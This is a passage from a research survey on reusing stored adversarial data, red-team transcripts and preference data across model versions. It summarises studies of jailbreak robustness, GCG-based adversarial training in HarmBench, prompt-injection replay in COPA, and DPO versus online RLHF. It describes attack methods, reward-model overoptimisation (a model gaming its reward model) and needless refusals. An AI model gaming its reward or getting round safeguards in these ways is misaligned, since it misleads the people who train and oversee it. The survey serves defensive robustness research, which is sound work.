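Some recorded failures are specific to one training run. A number called the random seed determines some of a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training examples. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data with different seeds. The original BERT had answered none of the development questions in its set exactly right, but the retrained copies answered an average of 19.7% of them exactly right. The average was 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF.

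So about a fifth of BERT's failures went away without any new data. A developer who replayed the stored questions on a retrained model would find that at most about 80% of them still caused failures, and could easily mistake the drop for the effect of a repair.

The effect on F1 is larger. The copy of RoBERTa that the workers attacked scored 5.9 on its test questions. Copies retrained with other seeds scored 26.7, and copies that also trained on fresh adversarial questions scored 45.9. More than half of the 40-point rise therefore came from retraining with a different seed. If the gains were measured from 5.9 instead of 26.7, the BiDAF questions would appear to give 91% of the benefit of fresh ones instead of 82%.

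Bartolo and colleagues recommend collecting examples against several copies of a model, so that the data depend less on the quirks of any single copy. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had already done this in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, where writers tried to fool a copy picked at random from a group trained with different seeds.

Larger language models show the same effect, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes models fine-tuned five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

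Chance also affects how a trained model responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reran the same prompts with different sampling seeds. The decision to refuse flipped in 7.8% of cases at temperature 0, the least random setting, and in 19.4% at temperature 1. But earlier work cited in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that prompts rank similarly in difficulty across models, so chance may matter most for borderline attacks, while the strongest may keep working.

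### Twenty rounds against a fixed or an updated model

Bartolo and colleagues collected each of their datasets against a single model, whereas a developer's archive usually spans many versions. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) came closer to this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, running 20 rounds of collection. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage. They used only ten passages so that the models could improve quickly from round to round.

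Three groups of workers wrote statements about these passages. The first group wrote without a model to fool. The second wrote against the same copy of RoBERTa in every round. The third also started with that copy, but Wallace and colleagues trained it further after each round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and about 7,000 per group remained after other workers checked the labels. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model, but the data also includes the statements that failed to fool it.

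The test consisted of about 1,000 statements on the same passages, which researchers wrote without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the data from the updated model produced the most accurate one, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

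The data from the fixed model were significantly better than ordinary data and significantly worse than the data from the updated model, both at the 5% level. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a newer model that was not used to collect the data. Its accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with the fixed model's data and 85.8% with the updated model's data. The fixed model's data therefore gave ALBERT about 93% of the gain that the updated model's data gave, and ordinary data gave 84%.

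The second group's data all came from attacks on the first version, so they were about as stale as possible. By the last round, 19 of the third group's 20 batches also came from attacks on earlier versions. The result therefore suggests that attacks spread across many versions are better training data than attacks on one old version. It does not show that a developer should keep only the latest batch, because no model in the main comparison was trained on the last round's data alone.

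The difference probably arose because workers facing the fixed model could reuse a trick in every round. They fooled it at a fairly constant rate, and their sentences stayed about equally complex. Workers facing the updated model fooled it less and less often and wrote increasingly complex sentences. Their data were also slightly more varied, with 25,600 distinct word pairs compared with 24,800 in the fixed-model data.

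### Rounds of attack on safety classifiers

The nearest precedent in safety is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, by Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019). They first trained a version of BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to classify messages as offensive or safe. Workers then wrote offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Each round yielded 1,000 such messages, and the researchers trained the next round's classifier on the Wikipedia comments and the messages from all rounds so far. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

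Attacking became harder with each repair. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The table gives each classifier's F1 at finding offensive messages, with precision and recall now counted over messages instead of words:

| Classifier | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Wikipedia comments |
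|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| After round 1 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 81.3 |
| After round 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 78.9 |
| After round 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| After 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 | 82.1 |

The zeros result from workers submitting only messages that those classifiers missed. The other scores show that later training mostly preserved earlier fixes. The final classifier scored almost as well as its predecessor on attacks from the first two rounds, and nearly 60 points higher on the newest attacks.

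The 32.1 in the second row is more surprising, because it means the round 1 classifier caught some attacks that the round 2 classifier missed, even though the round 2 classifier had trained on all the same data and more. Either the additional training created new weaknesses, or the two training runs differed by chance. The score is also evidence that training on old attacks can help a classifier catch newer ones, since a classifier trained on 1,000 ordinary offensive messages instead of the round 1 attacks scored only 12.3 on the same test.

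Over the three rounds of repairs, the share of the classifier's warnings on the Wikipedia comments that were correct fell from 85% to 71%. These false warnings are similar to a language model's needless refusals. The repairs also covered only single messages. When workers could reply to a conversation, where context can make a harmless sentence offensive, their average score against the final classifier rose back to 2.89.

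Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, compared old and new rounds more directly. They collected four rounds of about 10,000 entries each against a classifier of hate speech and then trained separate models on each round alone. The scores below are averages of the F1 for hateful and for harmless entries:

| Training data | Test on round 1 | Test on round 4 |
|---|---|---|
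| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Round 3 only | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 69.6 |
| All four rounds and older public datasets | 90.3 | 72.9 |

On the round 4 test, data from round 2 did better than data from round 4 itself, while data from round 1 did far worse. How the data were produced probably matters more here than their age. In round 1, writers relied on their own ideas. From round 2 on, they also slightly edited existing entries to turn hateful text into harmless text or the reverse, which forces a classifier to learn the distinction precisely. Round 2 writers also worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers.

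Results on the round 1 test support keeping old data. A model trained only on the latest round scored 72.3 on that test, about 18 points below the model trained on everything. Training on the newest attacks alone did not teach the model to recognise the oldest ones. The low score was not caused by forgetting earlier adversarial training, because each model started from the same general-purpose RoBERTa.

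### Results that favour fresh or ordinary data

Old data helped much less in Nie and colleagues' experiment. They collected three rounds of natural language inference examples, the first against BERT and the other two against RoBERTa. On the round 3 test set, BERT scored 28.8% before any adversarial training, 29.3% after training on round 1, and 33.4% after adding round 2, which is about what guessing would give. Adding round 3 data raised the score to 46.1%, so the two older rounds accounted for only about 27% of the total gain.

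This comparison is less controlled than Bartolo and colleagues', because round 3 had about 100,000 training examples and the older rounds had 62,000 combined. The older rounds also used only Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction and speech transcripts. But when Nie and colleagues compared equal amounts of data from each round, the later rounds were still more useful. Bartolo and colleagues kept the type of passage and the collection method constant, so their estimate of around 82% may apply only when little besides the model has changed.

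Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, dispute the more basic assumption that attacks make good training data at all. They randomly assigned workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups wrote about the same passages, so the differences between them were probably caused by the presence of a model.

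On Bartolo and colleagues' test questions, training on the adversarial data usually helped. After training on questions that had beaten BERT, RoBERTa correctly answered 21.9% of the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on 12 other datasets from different sources, models usually did better after training on the ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than ten percentage points on six. Mixing in the original training data narrowed the gap but didn't close it on every dataset.

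Kaushik and colleagues think that people trying to beat a model drift towards whatever it handles poorly. For instance, their adversarial sets had fewer questions about dates and people, and the set written against BERT had more questions that required arithmetic. The experiment had only one round and did not compare old data with fresh, but it shows that measuring the training value of adversarial data only on other attacks would miss a loss of performance elsewhere.

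Wallace and colleagues ran their 20 rounds partly to answer this objection, but they answered only about half of it. Training on adversarial data gave the highest accuracy on a test that no one had written to fool a model, but that test covered the same ten passages as the training data. On two tests with other material, models trained on any of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model.

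Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random sample of all the adversarially written questions usually made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model. Nie and colleagues found the reverse, with successful examples much more valuable. The difference may come from how thoroughly the labels were checked. Other people had confirmed the label of every successful example in Nie and colleagues' comparison, while Kaushik and colleagues had validators check only about a fifth of the questions. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is counted as a model error, so unchecked successes contain more than their share of mislabeled questions. The same could happen with red-team transcripts if the developer keeps every response that an unreliable judge marks as unsafe.

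### Applying the results to current language models

The most important difference is that RoBERTa had never seen the BiDAF questions before the experiment. A developer who restarts safety training on a new base model is in a similar position, because that model has learned from general text but not yet from attacks. The 82% figure is a reasonable first guess for that case, but a poor guide for a developer who continues to train an existing model, which has usually learned from the old records already.

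Each record contained a human-written example and a correct answer or label but, unlike a transcript, no harmful response from the model, so only the prompt could become stale. All the training was supervised, so the experiments don't show what happens when DPO lowers the probability of responses that the current model no longer produces. The correct answer to a reading question also stays the same from year to year, unlike a safety policy.

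Failures were common in these experiments too. Even RoBERTa failed on 44% of the questions workers wrote for it, so training on almost any large set of hard questions could correct many errors. If a model fails on only one attempt in a hundred, a stored set may contain very few examples that it still gets wrong. None of these experiments tested a model that fails so rarely.

BERT and RoBERTa learned from BiDAF's failures while BiDAF did not, so still larger models might generalise even better from old attacks. But they may no longer have most of the weaknesses those attacks exploited, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

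People soon applied the method to systems that write text. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), workers tried to make a chatbot write something offensive and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. These labeled conversations have the same parts as a red-team transcript and can be used to train either the chatbot or a classifier that screens its messages.

The findings on offensive messages and hate speech apply most directly to classifiers of this second kind, which developers still use as guardrails around language models. A guardrail can learn from stored examples without generating any responses. Vidgen and colleagues' round 1 test is a direct argument against retraining such a classifier from a general-purpose model on the latest attacks alone.

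## Experiments that reuse attacks across checkpoints of one training run

The models in the experiments with human-written adversarial data often differed in design and training. Checkpoints from a single training run differ much less, and a researcher can develop an attack against one checkpoint and test it on the next. Most of this work uses image classifiers, but a few groups have tried similar methods on language models.

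### Starting each attack from the previous one

Adversarial training of image classifiers is slow because generating the attacks takes a lot of computation. Each step of the standard attack computes the gradient of the model's loss, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change beyond a fixed limit. The total change to an image is called the perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training discards each perturbation after using it and starts again from the original image in the next epoch (one pass through the training data).

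Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a method called ATTA in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*. ATTA stores each image's perturbation at the end of an epoch. In the next epoch, the attack starts from the stored perturbation, takes one or more steps against the updated model, and stores the result. The size limit applies to the total change from the original image, so the perturbation can't keep growing. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs, ATTA discards the stored perturbations every ten epochs and restarts from small random ones.

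The stored perturbation also has to stay lined up with its image, because training crops and flips the images at random. ATTA reverses these transformations before storing the perturbation. Without that step, the model classified 42.6% of attacked CIFAR10 images correctly instead of 51.0%.

The method relies on attacks continuing to work from one epoch to the next. To check this, Zheng and colleagues made attacks on the checkpoints from the three epochs before a target checkpoint and ran them unchanged on the target. They compared the number of errors and the size of the loss on the source and target checkpoints, and both ratios were above 0.93 for all three sources. The ratios were lower for attacks made on models trained the same way with different random seeds.

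Attacks also get stronger as steps accumulate over epochs. On CIFAR10, one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the final checkpoint's loss as much as 12 ordinary steps against that checkpoint alone. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 40 accumulated steps matched 35 ordinary ones. The accumulated steps were about as effective as steps computed on the final checkpoint, even though nearly all of them used gradients from earlier checkpoints.

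The table compares models trained with and without stored perturbations:

| Attack used in training | CIFAR10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR10: training time | MNIST: accuracy under attack | MNIST: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 22.3% | 435 min | 15.8% | 226 s |
| One step from the stored perturbation | 51.0% | 134 min | 96.3% | 297 s |
| Many steps from the original image (10 on CIFAR10, 40 on MNIST) | 47.1% | 2,027 min | 96.2% | 3,933 s |

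The first two rows show the value of the store most directly, since both attacks take one step per epoch. According to the paper, ATTA is 12 times faster than many-step training on MNIST and 14 times faster on CIFAR10. Some of the CIFAR10 speedup probably comes from a shorter training schedule, because the ordinary one-step run took three times as long as ATTA with the same number of attack steps per epoch. This doesn't affect the MNIST speedup. With another training method, TRADES, one-step ATTA did slightly worse than ten ordinary steps on CIFAR10 (54.5% against 56.6%), and three-step ATTA nearly matched the ten-step result.

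### When old perturbations stop helping

ATTA periodically resets its perturbations because a model's parameters change drastically early in training. The boundaries between classes move, so a perturbation aimed at an early boundary may be useless against a later one. Without a reset, the attack would keep building on the outdated perturbation. On MNIST, however, ATTA reached 96.3% in 60 epochs without any resets, so the need for them depends on the task. The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, doesn't cover the reset, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

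Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained image classifiers for about 90 epochs without any attacks and saved the checkpoints. They made attacks on the checkpoints of one model and tried them on another, separately trained model. Attacks from roughly epochs 20 to 40 transferred best, even to fully trained targets. In one test, a multi-step attack made on the best intermediate checkpoint reduced the target's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 22.4% for the same attack made on the fully trained checkpoint.

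Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to the gradients of half-trained models, which resemble those of other models more closely, and to their loss, which changes more smoothly. An attack made on a half-trained model is therefore less likely to depend on that model's peculiarities. But when both models had gone through effective adversarial training, attacks from intermediate checkpoints no longer had an advantage.

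ATTA depends on attacks still working after a small update to the same model, whereas Miller and Vosoughi looked for the checkpoint that produces the best attacks on a different model. Their result is therefore compatible with ATTA's measurements, which show that attacks do transfer between neighbouring checkpoints of a robust model.

Together, the papers suggest that how long an attack keeps working depends on the training that follows it. Ordinary training doesn't specifically teach a model to resist an old attack, whereas adversarial training penalises the model for failing on it. Safety training for a language model is more like adversarial training, so a developer shouldn't expect attacks on a half-trained checkpoint to be unusually strong.

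### A pool of attacks for a language model

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to a language model. Their method, R2D2, uses an attack called GCG, which follows gradients to change a prompt's tokens step by step, making the model more likely to give a chosen harmful reply. Generating one such prompt from scratch for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU.

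R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 prompts, each paired with a harmful reply. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight prompts at random and improves them with five GCG steps against the current model. It then trains the model to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other abilities. Every 50 training steps, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

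With these settings, the method draws a given prompt about once every 22 training steps, so each attack starts from a slightly stale prompt, which the five GCG steps then update. Making all 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours, while the whole training run took 128.

The resulting model had a GCG attack success rate of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Only those two Llama models had lower average rates across all the attacks in HarmBench. Every attack succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base without R2D2. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for another model from the same family.

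The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes and revises the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need several kinds of attack. R2D2's training attacks were up to date but covered a narrow range, like the one-step attacks in Mądry and colleagues' experiment.

It is also unclear how much updating the pool contributed. Mazeika and colleagues contrast R2D2 with an earlier, unsuccessful attempt at adversarial training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. A fair test would train a second model on a frozen copy of R2D2's pool.

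### Forgetting earlier attacks

ATTA and R2D2 train against one kind of attack throughout. When training moves on to a new kind, robustness to the old one can fall sharply. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* by introducing four attacks one at a time while training a CIFAR10 classifier. The first attack limits the total change to the pixels, the second slightly distorts shapes, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth shifts colours.

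The table tracks the model's accuracy under the shape attack, which it first trained on in the second stage. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Attacks used in each new stage | Shape attack, just after learning it | After the per-pixel attack | After the colour attack | All four attacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
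| Newest attack only | 54.5% | 11.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| One known attack per batch, more often those causing more errors | 54.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 29.4% |
| Worst known attack for each image | 58.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 36.0% |

Training only on the newest attack almost eliminated the defence against the shape attack within two stages. Continuing to train on the earlier attacks as well preserved most or all of it. Dai and colleagues call this replay, but the training reruns each old attack method against the current model instead of reusing stored images. The result therefore supports keeping old kinds of attack in training, but it doesn't show that stored examples would work as well.

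Forgetting also depends on how similar the attacks are. With training on only the newest attack, accuracy under the first attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% when training moved to the shape attack. It then rose to 70.5% when training moved to the per-pixel attack, without any further training on the first attack. The first attack and the per-pixel attack both change pixel values directly, so a defence against one probably helps against the other.

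Some methods reduce forgetting without using old attacks. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's output scores. When the model trained on the newest attack alone, its accuracy under the shape attack after the next stage was 47.3% with the penalty and 11.2% without it. One stage later, accuracy with the penalty fell to 25.8%, so the penalty only slowed the forgetting.

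*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) compares its method with SSEAT, which stores attacked images. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SSEAT classified 54.8% of images correctly under the first attack, compared with 48.9% for standard adversarial training. The paper's own method reached 60.7% without storing any images. It gives each kind of attack its own small component for choosing among shared parts of the network, so that learning a new defence interferes less with the old ones. Because these results compare whole methods, they don't isolate the effect of replay. They suggest that some forgetting happens because all the defences share the same parameters, and a developer can change that sharing without keeping more data.

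### Replaying old prompts to language models

*COPA* (Sood, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) trained a language model on nine kinds of prompt injection in sequence. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. COPA keeps 60 examples from earlier stages, each with an attack prompt, a safe response and an unsafe one. It replays the prompts unchanged, but the current model writes new responses, which a judge scores for training with GRPO.

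COPA uses the stored responses only to choose which prompts to replay. It replays a prompt more often when the current model assigns a lower probability to the safe response relative to the unsafe one. Because these probabilities change during training, COPA recalculates them before each new kind of attack.

Sood and colleagues compared this with replaying prompts at random and with training by DPO. They measured forgetting as the average change in the model's defence against each kind of attack between the end of the stage that introduced it and the end of the sequence:

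| Training method | Attack success rate | Change in defence against earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with weighted replay | 3.5% | +2.8 points |
| GRPO with random replay | 16.3% | +0.3 points |
| DPO | 33.5% | −23.1 points |

Random replay already left almost no net forgetting, so the lower attack success rate with weighted replay must come largely from something other than reduced forgetting. A likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every response is safe, and the weighting favours prompts that the model is more likely to fail on. The DPO result fits the theoretical concern about training on stored responses, but the experiment doesn't directly test this explanation. The experiment also had no GRPO run without replay, so a model trained with GRPO might have forgotten little anyway.

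Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did include runs without replay, although their later training consisted of ordinary tasks instead of new attacks. Besides training on supplied answers to the stored prompts, they tried distillation, which trains the model to keep the output scores that the starting model gave on the same examples. The table gives averages over three task orders:

| | Mistral-7B: attack success rate | Mistral-7B: needless refusals | Llama-3-8B: attack success rate |
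|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% |

Both kinds of replay prevented the loss of safety. Distillation avoided most of the rise in needless refusals by keeping each model close to its starting point. This is useful if the earlier version was already safe, but otherwise it leaves most of that version's faults in place. In two more Mistral runs that combined both methods, raising the share of harmless prompts in the store from 30% to 50% cut needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points. The mix of prompts in the store therefore affects the result even when the store's size and age stay the same.

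A developer can also avoid some forgetting by restarting training from an earlier model. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran two rounds of attack and repair. For each repair, they trained the original model again on stored successful attacks instead of continuing from the latest version. This prevents one repair from overwriting another, but the developer has to keep the old attacks because the original model contains none of the earlier repairs.

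### From neighbouring epochs to successive releases

The figure of 0.93 does not estimate the residual success rate between releases, because the ATTA measurements cover checkpoints at most three epochs apart and successive releases may differ far more. A release made by briefly training the previous one further may be similar enough to it for many attacks to carry over. For a release built from a new base model, ATTA's comparison with separately seeded models is more relevant, and transfer was lower between those models even though they shared a design and training data. Even within one run, ATTA discards its CIFAR10 perturbations after ten epochs.

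An old attack may still be a useful starting point after it stops working. In the experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues, the attacking model analyzed its failed prompts, then revised them or proposed new strategies. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common kind of successful attack in the first round, at about a quarter of successes. In the second round they made up less than 5%, and technical abstraction and indirect questions were the most common. A dataset of only the first round's successes would therefore have poorly represented the attacks that worked in the second. The experiment doesn't show whether learning from earlier attempts was faster than starting from nothing.

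Starting from old attacks also has drawbacks. An image perturbation can be adjusted gradually, but a prompt changes by whole tokens, and a small edit may break it. An attacker that always starts from old successes may also keep finding similar weaknesses, which is one reason to replace part of the pool, as R2D2 does.

Dai and colleagues' results help in deciding whether to continue training the old model or start again. On CIFAR10, training on the four attacks in sequence, with replay and the penalty, took 26.9 hours and gave an average accuracy under attack of 58.9%. Training from scratch on all four, with the method that targets the worst attack on each image, took 61.1 hours and gave 54.2%. However, the model trained from scratch withstood all four attacks on slightly more images (37.4% compared with 34.9%), and training from scratch did better overall on two other datasets.

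Both approaches reran the old attack methods on the current model. A developer can do the same with automated attacks by keeping the attack programs as well as their output, then running the programs on each release to generate new examples of old kinds of attack. Repeating human attacks costs more, so stored prompts from human attackers are harder to replace.

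## Experiments on old and fresh preference data

Preference data are also expensive to replace, because someone has to label every pair. Several research groups have measured how much worse a language model performs when it learns from stored responses instead of newly written ones. Most of them tested helpfulness, summarising or mathematics, so their results may not fully apply to safety training.

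### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early attempt to keep preference data fresh. Paid workers talked to Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn, or the more harmful one if their task was red-teaming. Anthropic used these choices for RLHF and had the workers compare responses from the resulting model. It updated the models about once a week for five weeks, each time training new ones on the old and new comparisons together.

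The aim was to limit reward-model overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to earn high scores from the reward model without giving answers that people like better. Bai and colleagues measured the problem by splitting their stored comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to score well with the first reward model and scored its responses with the second. The two scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher scores than the second, so the language model was probably benefiting from errors that only the first made. Bai and colleagues thought that reward models became unreliable at high scores because the stored data contained few responses that good, and that a better language model would supply them.

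Workers clearly preferred the models trained with the added data, but those models had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues used the same settings to compare two helpfulness datasets of equal size. One had about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and the other had about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages of collection. Workers clearly preferred the language model trained with the dataset from all three stages.

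This result supports adding newer data, but it does not isolate the effect of age. A third of the mixed dataset was as old as the other dataset, and no model was trained on the newest third alone. The middle third also came from the original language model, not a later checkpoint, and its responses were better because a reward model picked the best of several (usually 16). Bai and colleagues also expect that the workers improved during the project, which would have made the later data better for an unrelated reason.

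Anthropic refreshed the red-team comparisons far less than the helpfulness comparisons:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Original model, with a reward model picking the best response | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons came from the first stage, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. The final assistant was trained on all of these data, so it learned about harmful responses almost entirely from a model that had not been trained with RLHF. The old comparisons still helped, since models trained on both kinds of data were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on helpfulness data alone. However, Bai and colleagues did not compare them with fresh red-team data.

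### The same training with old or new responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the source of the responses more carefully in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used four public preference datasets: one on summaries, two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness, and one from Chat Arena, where users compare chatbots. They relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model (a reward model that compares two responses directly) and used it in place of human judgement throughout.

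In the offline version, a language model with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online version, a preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs. The language model then generated two new responses to each prompt, the smaller preference model chose the better one, and the language model trained on the resulting pair. Both versions used the same prompts, the same starting model and the same loss, IPO, which is a close relative of DPO. The online version therefore had the same human information as the offline version, but used it to judge new responses.

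Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because training too far with either eventually made the responses worse. Online training generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was better on all four tasks, by a larger margin for summarising and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since they tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

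They then tested several possible explanations, including that online training covers a wider range of responses. To check this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained the starting model on them offline. This worked little better than training on the original offline data, except on Chat Arena, where it came much closer to online training. When they kept the pairs in their original order, offline training reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences.

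The shuffled and ordered datasets contained the same pairs with the same labels, so only the timing differed. A pair was more useful when the model training on it was close to the checkpoint that generated it. Tang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of shuffling. Performance stayed constant at first and then dropped significantly as shuffling increased, which suggests that only a large mismatch does much harm. Shuffling imitates an old archive imperfectly, though, because the model also trains on some pairs from later checkpoints.

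The quality of the stored responses did not explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the final online model write both responses in every pair and the largest preference model label the pairs. The new responses were much better than those in the original dataset, but training the starting model on these pairs improved it only slightly.

To see whether the loss was responsible, they replaced IPO with supervised training on the better response from each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chat Arena. But with this loss, training on shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training itself. So the order of the data mattered more when training also lowered the probability of a rejected response. This fits the theoretical concern that much of DPO's training can go into lowering the probability of responses the model no longer writes.

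Tang and colleagues increased the language model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The disadvantage of shuffled data shrank considerably on two of the three tasks. The disadvantage of ordinary offline data shrank more slowly.

Bringing the responses closer to the starting model was the most useful change to the offline data. In the weakest datasets, both responses in each pair came from online checkpoints saved after 800 or 4,000 training steps. Datasets worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. A larger quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself.

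For a developer starting from the current checkpoint, this is a reason to generate at least one new response to each old prompt. However, Tang and colleagues' unhelpful responses came from checkpoints better than the starting model, while a developer's archived responses come from worse ones. Rejected responses from a worse checkpoint may include failures that the current model still has, or only failures that it stopped making long ago.

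### How much delay training tolerates

Reinforcement learning often trains on slightly stale responses. Lambert explains that some responses take much longer to generate than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves processors idle. Developers can avoid this by generating responses and training the model at the same time on separate processors, but the responses then come from a checkpoint one or more updates behind the model in training.

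Lanchantin and colleagues varied this delay directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO while a copy of the model wrote the responses. They updated the copy after every training step, at longer intervals, or not at all. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with an update after every step. On mathematics, a program checked the answers. On ordinary user requests, an existing open-source reward model scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness that uses GPT-4 as the judge:

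| Updates to the model writing the responses | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| DPO, never updated | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | not tested |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | not tested | 78.7% |
| DPO, every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
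| GRPO, every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Without updates, DPO gave 56% of the improvement from online training on Math500, 44% on NuminaMath and 46% on AlpacaEval. An update every 100 steps recovered nearly all of the improvement on mathematics, and an update every ten steps did the same on AlpacaEval. On mathematics, many of the smaller differences among the updated versions are within the margin of error.

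The responses in the version without updates came from the starting model, so they were fresh when training began and became stale only as the model changed during the run. If a developer used pairs from a previous release, the responses would already differ from the starting model's own, and the mismatch would grow during training. The figures of 44% to 56% may therefore be optimistic for that case.

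Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tested delays with more training methods. Their main task was summarising Reddit posts, with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They generated enough responses for a set number of updates, from 1 to 64, trained on all of them, and then generated more with the updated model. The training runs had 256 updates, so at the longest delay the model generated responses only four times.

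Performance generally fell as the delay grew, but increasing the delay from one update to two made little difference. With PPO, the traditional reinforcement-learning method for RLHF, staleness mainly slowed training. Models trained with different delays reached similar win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, but those with longer delays had moved less far from it by the end of training. This suggests that longer training could recover some of the lost performance, at least for the delays tested.

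DPO with regular updates tolerated old responses best, and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at the longest delay. DPO did poorly on fixed data, but in this experiment even the oldest responses were only 63 updates old, and the model eventually replaced them. Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that supervised training on the better of two responses lost more performance than DPO. They suggest that the contrast between the two responses makes DPO more robust. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggested the opposite, so DPO's advantage may depend on how far the model has moved from the responses.

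Increasing the language model from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters made it more tolerant of delay. The largest model lost little performance even with a delay of 64 updates. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more tolerant of stale responses.

A delay of one update did not measurably reduce performance in larger tests. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with and without the delay, and both versions beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time, up from 31.8% before this training. The delayed version took 38% less time to train. On grade-school math problems, a smaller model scored 52.6% with the delay and 52.2% without it.

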